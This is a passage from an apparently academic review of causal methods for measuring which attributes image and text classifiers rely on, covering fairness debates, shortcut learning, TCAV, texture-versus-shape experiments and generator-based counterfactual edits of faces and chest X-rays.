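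Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain the same distinction using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. For the controlled direct effect of sex, one imagines that everyone applies to the same department and changes only the sex on the form. For the natural direct effect, one makes the same change but lets people apply where they like.

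Choosing among these effects can require a moral judgement. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier that selects applicants for physically demanding work. Gender affects physical strength, which the job requires, and may also affect the number of children, which they suggest an employer should not hold against anyone. They therefore compare the prediction for a woman as she is with a prediction that changes her gender and gives her the number of children she would have had as a man, but keeps her strength the same. No dataset contains that number of children, so making this comparison for a single applicant requires equations for how the attributes arise. Editing a photograph is easier in this respect because the experimenter can choose the hair length directly, but the experimenter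 still has to decide whether it should change.

### When the attribute consists of what one holds fixed

Hair length can vary separately from facial features. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race cannot be separated in this way, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex. They hold the constructivist view that these categories consist partly of social patterns, such as which departments people apply to and what others expect of them, rather than being bodily traits that cause those patterns. If they are right, an experimenter who holds these patterns fixed to isolate sex removes part of what the experiment was meant to study.

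Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. Suppose a researcher wants to know the direct effect of being Catholic, apart from Sunday Mass and belief in the infallibility of the Pope. The researcher could easily tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass. The problem is that Mass and the papacy are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so if no Catholic had anything to do with either, being Catholic would be a different category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with trying to study water by removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion with different properties.

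The objection is to an assumption called modularity, which says that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. The path-specific effects method also assumes modularity. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that this method counts more kinds of effect as discriminatory but still treats race as a variable at the top of a diagram that can be switched from one value to another.

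The objection would have wide consequences if it succeeded. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many people regard experiments of this type as the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and that both American law and fairness criteria for algorithms use the same causal notion.

In reply, the statisticians Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 to study the effect of perceived race. The experiment then changes what the decision-maker perceives, without changing the candidate's race. Kohler-Hausmann answers that this requires strong assumptions, for instance that all decision-makers share a single concept of each race and that it makes no difference how they come to perceive it. The approach also excludes, by design, any effect race had on the candidates' lives before the encounter. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that the proposal has nevertheless become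 the predominant view among causal inference researchers, and they warn that courts may come to accept or dismiss discrimination claims based on such studies.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives the more useful reply that such experiments vary a signal of the category, not the category itself. Weinberger discusses a society invented by Kohler-Hausmann, in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes would miss the point, since people make way for Royals and not for capes. Weinberger accepts this explanation of why people step aside, but giving a commoner a cape and a stick is still a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on pavements. The test works because the cape normally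 goes with the status, and nobody has to become a Royal. Experiments that swap the names on CVs work the same way.

This reply is stronger for classifiers than for people. A classifier receives only pixels or words, so an experimenter could vary only a signal. The constructivist objection doesn't invalidate the measured response to that signal, but it does limit what one can conclude from it. A CV classifier that ignores first names may still respond to a career break or a women's college. If these are part of what sex is as a social category, a zero effect for names does not show that the classifier ignores sex.

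Weinberger also concedes that causal facts alone cannot settle what to hold fixed. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests discrimination based on sex. But a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination based on sexual orientation. Choosing between the comparisons means deciding what belongs to the category of sex and why the law protects it.

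### Inputs that natural data never contain

Even a clean edit can produce an input unlike the training data. Suppose that of 100 photographs, 45 show a car and a bicycle, 5 show only a car, 50 show neither, and none shows a bicycle alone. Three bicycle detectors each return 0.7 for photographs with both objects and 0.2 for the rest. When an experimenter edits out the cars that appear with bicycles, the first detector still returns 0.7, the second returns 0.2 and the third returns 0.95. The effect of a car on these photographs is 0 for the first, +0.50 for the second and −0.25 for the third. But the training data contained no bicycle without a car, so nothing in training determined the scores on the edited photographs. A critic can say that these scores are accidents and are little evidence of how the detectors handle real photographs.

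One answer is that the scores still distinguish mechanisms, as the query on x1 and x2 did. The first detector needs only a bicycle, while the second also needs a car. Spirtes and Scheines explicitly allow an experimenter to set variables to values that have zero probability in the population. An intervention is supposed to break the usual pattern, so breaking it is not an objection.

The third detector is more troublesome because its 0.95 may come from something the network does only with strange inputs. If we use its response to edited photographs to infer that it relies on the car in natural ones, we assume that it processes both in the same way, and with a large network this could be false. To gather evidence, experimenters can remove the car in several ways, or use the same tool to remove an object that should not matter. If the score changes only when the car disappears, and by a similar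 amount each time, the strangeness of the edit is a less likely explanation.

The other answer is that data shift. If the detectors are used in a city with car-free cycle paths, where 30 photographs in every 100 show a bicycle alone, the second detector will miss all 30, although it matched the first on every photograph in the original set. Testing on the edited photographs would have revealed this weakness beforehand. This argument is stronger when the edited inputs resemble ones the model might later receive. A photograph of a bicycle on an empty street does, but one with a person hidden behind a grey box probably doesn't.

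An experimenter can avoid this objection by averaging only over inputs whose edited versions sometimes occur naturally. But then the effect can't be measured for features that always occur together, where the two measures differ most. The same disagreement arises over Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features.

### What an experimenter has to specify

*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* advises researchers to state the treatment, the outcome and the target population before they do any statistics. "Weight loss" is too vague a treatment, since people lose weight through exercise, depression, cancer and amputation. With a classifier, the outcome is the score, but the experimenter has to describe the edit, what it holds fixed, and which inputs they average over.

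A description of the edit should give the starting and final values and the procedure, including the full instruction if a language model does the rewriting. It should also list what stays fixed, including attributes that normally change along with the edited one, such as hair and makeup when the face changes. For a total or path-specific effect, it must also state the assumed causal relations among the attributes. The same edit can have different effects in different populations, as with the natural direct effects of 0.08 and 0.02.

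For others to be able to check a claim that a classifier relies on gender, it has to specify which features were changed, which were kept the same, which images were used and how much the score changed. For example, one could claim that replacing male facial features with female ones, while keeping hair, makeup, lighting and background the same, raises the mean score by 0.08 on the men's portraits in the test set.

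## Shortcuts: when a correlation in the training data becomes reliance

Researchers who build their own image datasets can redraw any image with one attribute changed, so they know exactly what differs between the two versions. Several groups have used such datasets to find out when a classifier comes to rely on an attribute that merely correlates with the label.

The correlation between an attribute and the label is a third quantity, separate from the association and the model's reliance. It is a property of the training data and exists before anyone trains a model.

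For an accurate classifier, the data almost completely determine the association. Let Y be the label. If the score is close to 1 whenever Y is 1 and close to 0 otherwise, the mean score of any group is close to the share of the group with Y = 1. Therefore

association ≈ P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0)

Computing the right-hand side doesn't require running the classifier, so an association of this size is no evidence about which features the classifier uses.

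### Planted correlations

Goyal and colleagues planted correlations of different strengths in four sets of images. The simplest set uses the red and green bars described earlier, but with different percentages of red in each class. For each version they trained a small network and, as before, recoloured the test bars to measure the effect of colour.

They also pasted a cut-out of an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. For celebrity portraits, the network had to tell women from men, and the attribute was blonde hair. Nobody can redraw a real portrait exactly, so they estimated the effects with StarGAN, a model that edits hair colour.

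| Images (classes) | Attribute | Share with it in each class | Effect | Association | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (horizontal, vertical) | Red | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | Red | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | Red | 98%, 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | Red | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes (bathroom, shower) | Pasted object | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
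| Scenes | Pasted object | 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | Pasted object | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Portraits (women, men) | Blonde hair | 60%, 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Portraits | Blonde hair | 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The association is larger than the effect in every row. For the bars, it is close to the approximation above. If the two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier would have associations of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in the four bar datasets, whether or not it used colour.

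A network can rely more on an attribute when its correlation with the label is weaker. The network described earlier, trained with 90% and 10% red bars, ignored colour even though colour's correlation with the label was 0.80. When the network was trained with 99% and 50% red bars, the correlation was only about 0.56, yet recolouring a bar changed the score by 0.39. One possible reason is that green predicts the label more reliably in the second dataset, where 98% of green bars are vertical, than in the first, where 90% are. The amount of training data may matter too, since Goyal and colleagues say that the network learned to ignore colour "with enough training data".

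Reliance also depends on how hard the task is without the attribute. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easily confused. When they used scenes that were easier to tell apart, the pasted object had zero effect on the networks' output.

The fourth set contains handwritten digits, each tinted with a colour close to the typical colour of its class. The effect here is the mean absolute change across the ten class probabilities. It cannot exceed 0.2, because a complete switch from one digit to another changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1. The effect was 0.094 and the association 0.154 when the colours varied least within each class, and so predicted the digit best. These figures fell to 0.058 and 0.118 when the colours varied most. A very deep network relied on colour more than a simple one with two convolutional layers, so greater capacity did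 not prevent reliance on the shortcut.

### Why TCAV scores follow the correlation

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is a widely used method for explaining image classifiers. An analyst collects examples with and without an attribute, records the network's internal activations for each, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This gives a direction in activation space that represents the attribute. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for that class.

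If most of the red examples are horizontal bars, the direction from green to red also points partly from vertical to horizontal. A step in that direction can then raise the "horizontal" score even in a network that ignores colour. TCAV also counts how often the class score rises, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent response can produce the maximum TCAV score. This would explain why Goyal and colleagues found a TCAV score of 1.0 in the dataset with 90% and 10% red bars, where colour had zero effect. Conditional Shapley values, another explanation method, can reflect correlations in a similar way.

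Later work also found little agreement between TCAV and interventions. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) hid the part of each image that showed an attribute and measured the change in the classifier's output. Across attributes, the rank correlation between this change and the TCAV score was 0.19 to 0.32 for three classifiers of faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for three classifiers of everyday scenes. Tokas and colleagues are proposing a rival method, and hiding part of an image is a crude intervention, but correlations this low are hard to attribute to crude masking alone. They also point out that the TCAV direction for the same model changes when an analyst picks different example images.

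### What makes a network use a feature

If two features always agree in the training data, as x1 and x2 did earlier, a network can fit the data equally well with either, but training tends to favour one of them. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Images in one class always had a zero and a car, and images in the other always had a one and a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, they replaced only one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image.

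When they did this to the digits, four standard image networks performed no better than chance, but when they did it to the vehicles, the outputs hardly changed. The networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them had reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. On the original images, the presence of a truck therefore had an association of almost 1 with the output and an effect of almost 0 on it.

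Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In one artificial dataset, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of many complex features predicted it perfectly. Including the simple feature in training lowered the networks' accuracy from 100% to about 95%, even on test data of the same kind as the training data. When Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature, the accuracy of the networks trained with it fell to 50%. Combining several networks did not remove the bias.

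Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Natural images seldom contain two features that are so easy to separate, so a classifier trained on them may rely less completely on a single feature.

A few counterexamples in the training data may not prevent a shortcut. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network to predict two attributes, A and B, from points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A determines the blade and B the distance from the centre, so B has the simpler boundary. The two attributes were equal in 39,600 training examples, and the researchers set B at random in another 400. The network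 predicted A with 99.97% accuracy when A and B were equal, but with only 58.56% accuracy when B was random. Giving the 400 examples as much total weight as all the others raised accuracy to 68.65% when B was random, but lowered it to 93.24% when A and B were equal. Sreekumar and Boddeti had more success when they also required the network's internal features for A and B to be independent on those 400 examples.

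Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it no more often, then made the shortcut more available by scaling it up in the input. Because both features were noisy, even an optimal classifier would have relied on the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did.

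When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. The excess reliance was larger in deeper networks. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18, a standard network, relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even if that shape's colour was less predictive of the label.

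This may be why backgrounds so often become shortcuts. The Waterbirds dataset places pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land. On this dataset, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Hermann and colleagues then enlarged the birds, removed parts of the backgrounds, or removed the backgrounds' colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched background, such as water birds on land.

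They also derive a rule for how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature if

a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(core) × μ(core)

where a is availability and μ is a number that increases with predictivity. For predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 outweighs a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 once it is about 1.24 times as available. The exact threshold depends on several approximations in the proof. Hermann and colleagues also prove that a purely linear network has no preference for the more available feature.

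Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a different conclusion about linear networks because they drop one of those approximations, namely that the examples in each group lie very close together. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. The NTK divides a network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that determines how quickly the network learns it. After training for time t at learning rate η, the error in a pattern is e^(−ηλt) times its initial value. If most training examples contain the shortcut, the patterns that follow the shortcut have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

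Learning a shortcut first does not explain why it still matters at the end of training. Lim and colleagues model the data as clusters and calculate how strongly a fully trained linear network weights the direction of each one. If the directions are at right angles to one another, the weight is

w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1, and compare a cluster containing 45% of the examples with one containing 5%, as in the photographs of cars and bicycles. If σ² is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the common combination has more than six times the influence of the rare one. If σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Shortcuts in a linear network therefore persist when the examples in each cluster vary widely, as they do in most real datasets.

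Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on celebrity portraits. The shortcut labels were more available than the true labels, though less predictive. They identified the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. They also report that their measure of availability can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

### What joint data can reveal about reliance

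All these experiments needed an intervention to measure reliance. But if we know how the data came about, joint data can sometimes rule out the claim that a model ignores an attribute. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study models whose output never changes when the attribute changes, whatever the input. They call this property counterfactual invariance, and it is stricter than an average effect of zero. They prove that a model with this property must satisfy a particular independence condition on joint data, and that which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

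Suppose a model predicts the star rating of a film review from its text, and the attribute is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the features. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films, a model that ignores genre will still give higher scores to reviews of romantic comedies. But among reviews with the same true rating, its scores must be independent of genre.

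Now suppose a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading the text, so the features cause the label. Suppose also that sentiment is correlated with votes only because book reviewers are more cheerful and readers of book reviews vote more often. If the model ignores sentiment, its scores must then be independent of sentiment across all reviews, so the association between them is zero.

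Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would be misleading here. A gloomy review of shoes has to be better written than a cheerful review of a book to get as many votes, so among reviews with equal votes, the gloomy ones tend to be better written. A model that responds only to the writing will therefore score them higher. If the correlation instead comes from how someone selected examples for the dataset, the independence usually has to hold among examples with the same label, as it does for film reviews.

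In the experiment with bars, the label helps determine the image. If a network ignores colour, its score must therefore have no association with colour among the horizontal bars or among the vertical ones, even if the overall association is 0.21. An analyst can check for these associations without editing any images.

A model can pass this check and still rely on the attribute. In the images of digits and vehicles, every image in a class has the same kind of vehicle, so there is nothing to compare. A model can also fail the check without relying on the attribute. Among photographs with bicycles, those that also show cars may show more of the street, and a bicycle detector that responds to streets will then score them higher. Veitch and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, which they name as the main limitation of their work.

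They also trained BERT, a small language model, with a penalty for violating the independences. In one dataset of clothing reviews, they altered the spelling of "the" and "a" so that it predicted the rating, then switched the spellings to test the model. With the penalty suited to data in which the label causes the text, the switch changed 1.4% of predicted labels. With the other penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and accuracy fell sharply. When the attribute was the sentiment of real reviews and the label again caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment than training with no penalty did. Trying to remove a shortcut by forcing the overall association to zero can therefore increase the model's reliance on it.

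### Attributes that a classifier should respond to

Some attributes matter to the label even though their correlation with it is misleading. A 2022 paper by Joshi, Pan and He, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrasts punctuation in a review, which is irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion, with negation. The word "not" is not sufficient for a negative label, since "not bad" is mild praise. But it is necessary in "not good", because the review would be positive without it. A model that treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review has learned a shortcut, but it still needs the word to distinguish "good" from "not good".

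Joshi, Pan and He formalise the distinction with two probabilities from causal inference. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature from an example with both the feature and the label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. Both are low for punctuation, while negation is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Counterfactual invariance is a reasonable goal for punctuation but not for negation. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that an invariant model discards information that the attribute influences, even when that information would be useful in every setting.

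Kumar and colleagues instead estimate each attribute's effect on the label, then train the classifier so that the attribute has the same effect on its output. For a purely spurious attribute, the target effect is zero. They prove that, for a simple linear classifier, the method needs only the correct ranking of the attributes' effects, not their exact sizes, which helps when the estimates are poor.

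Negation would still be a problem for this method. If adding "not" turns positive sentences negative about as often as it turns negative sentences positive, its average effect on the label is close to zero. The training penalty compares the classifier's response on each example with that average, so it would push the classifier towards ignoring negation. Avoiding this would require a separate target for each context.

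### Texture or shape: two interventions that disagree

Interventions can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same kind of network. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers at the time. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, using software that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, the network ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time, while people chose the shape 95.9% of the time.

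The preference for texture came from the training data, at least in large part. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the repainted images do not isolate texture, because repainting also transfers colours and small pieces of shape. It also covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the image. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

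Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture, removed colour, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the squares. Shuffling a three-by-three grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while shuffling a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

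| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. Their results contradict the cue-conflict results less directly than the two titles suggest, because the experiments measure different things. Cue-conflict images test which cue the network follows when two cues indicate different classes, while suppression tests whether the network can still find the right answer when one cue is weak and the others are intact.

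A single model can produce both results. Suppose a network gives each category 0.6 points if the texture matches and 0.4 if the shape matches, then chooses the category with the most points. It will always call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, because the elephant has 0.6 points and the cat 0.4. If someone removes the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, the cat's score falls by 0.6, from 1 to 0.4, but every other category has 0, so accuracy does not fall. Measuring the change in score would have revealed the reliance on texture, but measuring accuracy does not show it when another cue is enough for the right answer.

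The suppression experiment also removes more of one cue than of the other. Burgert and colleagues measured that the kind of smoothing they used left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a six-by-six grid left only about 18% of the shape. This imbalance could explain some of the difference between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates hard edges between the squares, which could cause errors unrelated to the missing shape. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a similar problem in their own tests with silhouettes and line drawings, which a network may fail on simply because they look so unlike photographs. They designed the cue-conflict images to avoid this problem.

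Burgert and colleagues also repeated their tests on networks trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was suppressed, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. All the networks were ResNet-50s, so a finding about texture or shape in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not carry over to one trained on other images.

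## Changing one attribute in an image

To change one attribute of a face or a medical scan, researchers use a generator, a neural network that produces realistic images and can vary them. The effect they measure depends on how well the generator changes that attribute without changing others.

### Gender classifiers and skin colour

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as female or male. They used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits from the websites of six national parliaments in northern Europe and Africa. The programs made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group, which suggested that they handled dark skin badly, at least in women.

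Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation experimentally in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They trained two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one on celebrity portraits and one on FairFace, a collection better balanced by race, gender and age. On the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers also did worst on dark-skinned women.

But hair length is confounded with skin colour in these portraits. Almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, while more of the dark-skinned women do. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 10% of the light-skinned women and 70% of the dark-skinned women have short hair, the error rate is 6.5% for light-skinned women and 15.5% for dark-skinned women. Skin colour is then associated with a 9-percentage-point difference in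 error rate but has no effect on it.

To separate the two attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight synthetic faces. The faces in a set resemble one another but cover every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and female or male features. They removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

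Skin colour made no consistent difference to the error rate among faces of the same gender and hair length. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, but hair length made little difference for men. A regression on all the labelled attributes showed clear effects of facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age. The coefficients for dark and light skin were the smallest of the 17 in the regression.

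An engineer who relied on the portraits would add dark-skinned women to the training data, while one who relied on the experiment would add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children, teenagers and perhaps older people. The classifier trained on celebrities, for instance, often labelled baby boys as female.

The experiment shows that the pattern in the portraits can arise without an effect of skin colour. It does not show that this happened in the commercial programs, which Balakrishnan and colleagues chose not to test because the makers can change them at any time. It also does not make the original error rates wrong, since dark-skinned women in the benchmark did receive more wrong labels, whatever the reason. Balakrishnan and colleagues also write that experimental measurements are valid across populations, which would be true if the effects of different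 attributes added up. But hair length mattered for women and hardly at all for men, so its average effect depends on the proportion of women in the population.

### How the edits work and how they go wrong

The generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers called a latent vector into a face. Balakrishnan and colleagues sampled 5,000 vectors, asked people to label the resulting faces, and fitted a linear model for each attribute that predicts the label from the vector. The weights of each model form a direction in the space of latent vectors, and moving a vector in that direction changes the attribute. The researchers used human labels because an automatic labeller's biases would have passed into the directions.

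These directions overlap. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the hair direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length 1 in the hair direction also moves the face 0.6 in the gender direction. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from the hair direction leaves (0, 0.8), which changes the predicted hair length without changing the predicted gender. With more attributes, the corrected direction has to be at right angles to the original direction of every other attribute. Shortening the hair made faces look more masculine before this correction but not after it.

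The correction guarantees only that the linear models' predictions for the other attributes stay the same, and those predictions can be wrong. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, although facial hair was one of the modelled attributes. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings, which had no fitted direction.

Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore made two further corrections. They had people label every test image, with five judgements per attribute, and used those labels in place of the intended values. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but people saw a man, the image counted as a man. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each labelled attribute changes the odds of an error while the others stay fixed:

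log( P(error) / (1 − P(error)) ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the face has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Because people labelled both hair and beards, this can separate their effects. Without this separation, a beard that appears with longer hair could make a man easier to recognise and hide an effect of his hair, which is probably why hair length seemed not to matter for men.

Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that a regression coefficient measures an attribute's causal effect only if the formula fits, the regression includes every relevant attribute, and it excludes any attribute influenced by the one being measured. Their regression includes makeup and beards, which gender influences, so its coefficient for gender is closer to a direct effect than to a total one. The formula also assumes that effects add up, but their data show that age and gender interact.

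Neither correction can deal with an attribute that nobody labelled. A classifier may recognise a woman more easily if she wears earrings. If dark skin did cause errors, the added earrings could have offset them, and the experiment would have shown no effect. People also can't label changes too subtle to see, and such changes may still alter a network's output. Discarding faces of ambiguous gender probably removed some of the images where an effect of skin colour would have been easiest to detect.

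### Later experiments with faces

Skin colour had almost no effect on two gender classifiers, but that finding does not generalize to other tasks. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 48,000 pairs of synthetic face images and 555,000 human judgements to test three programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The programs were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones.

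In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) reused faces from that project to study CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. They measured how much higher CLIP scored a face with a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" than with the same phrase without the adjective. Their 18,000 images came from 100 starting faces, with race, gender, age, smile, lighting and pose varied separately.

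In this study's synthetic faces, CLIP's scores for Black women differed from those of every other group. Their competence scores fell steeply with age, and smiling raised their scores more than any other group's on four of the eight measures, including warmth and competence. The age trends for Black women were not evident in two widely used collections of real photographs. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age, but neither collection has labels for smiling or lighting. Differences in smiling and lighting could therefore cancel out an effect of age in the averages or add enough noise to obscure it.

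The synthetic faces could also have caused some of the pattern. Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between their race and gender groups, and they made every group from the same 100 starting faces. They tested only one version of CLIP and warn against generalising from it.

### Finding attributes without naming them first

These experiments can test only the attributes that someone thought of. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which searches for attributes that change a classifier's output, and people name them afterwards.

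StylEx trains a generator for one classifier. An encoder turns each photograph into a latent vector, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from this vector and the classifier's output. Training penalises the generator if the classifier scores the rebuilt image differently from the original, so the generator has to preserve whatever details the classifier uses. As an intermediate step, the generator computes a long list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which each control a single visible property.

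A search then finds the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. To explain the label "cat", it takes images that the classifier does not label as cats, raises and lowers each coordinate in turn, and records the average change in the "cat" score. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. People then look at the edited images and say what changed. When describing the top coordinate for an age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses".

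The paper compares this search with an earlier method that selects coordinates by association, picking those whose values differ most between the classes. The table shows how often changing up to ten of the chosen coordinates reversed the classifier's decision.

| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, chosen by effect | Ordinary generator, chosen by association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% | 0% |
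| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

A search that selects coordinates by their effect on the output will do well on a test of that effect. But the gap for faces is large enough to show that the coordinates that differ most between two classes are often not the ones the classifier responds to. On retinal images, neither search worked with an ordinary generator, because the generator produced only healthy-looking eyes.

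A coordinate may still change more than its name suggests. If the "glasses" coordinate also deepened the wrinkles around the eyes, its effect on the classifier's output would include the effect of the wrinkles. According to the paper, an edit can change the classifier's output without changing the true label, so adding glasses may raise the predicted age even if glasses are not a sign of age.

### Attribute amplification in chest X-rays

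Unintended changes are harder to spot in medical images than in photos of faces. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) studied a generator that edits the patient's race, sex or disease status in a chest X-ray. The disease was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

After ordinary training, the generator often failed to make the requested change. A second training stage therefore used separate networks to predict each attribute from the edited image, and trained the generator to make those predictions match the intended labels. This made the edits effective, but it also exaggerated attributes that should have stayed the same. For example, changing a healthy man's X-ray into a woman's could also make it look healthier.

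This happens because the second stage uses labels of 0 or 1. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the disease predictor gives it a probability of 0.65. When the generator edits the patient's race, training still rewards it for pushing that probability towards 1. Xia and colleagues fix this by using the predictor's original output, here 0.65, as the target for every attribute that the edit should not affect. They call these targets soft labels.

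Amplification was measured with the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. If the AUC for an unedited attribute is higher on the edited images than on real ones, the edit has made that attribute too obvious.

| Attribute edited | Attribute that should not change | AUC, real images | AUC, 0-or-1 labels | AUC, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
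| Sex | Disease | 94.2% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Race | Disease | 94.2% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Disease | Race | 93.8% | 97.3% | 93.8% |
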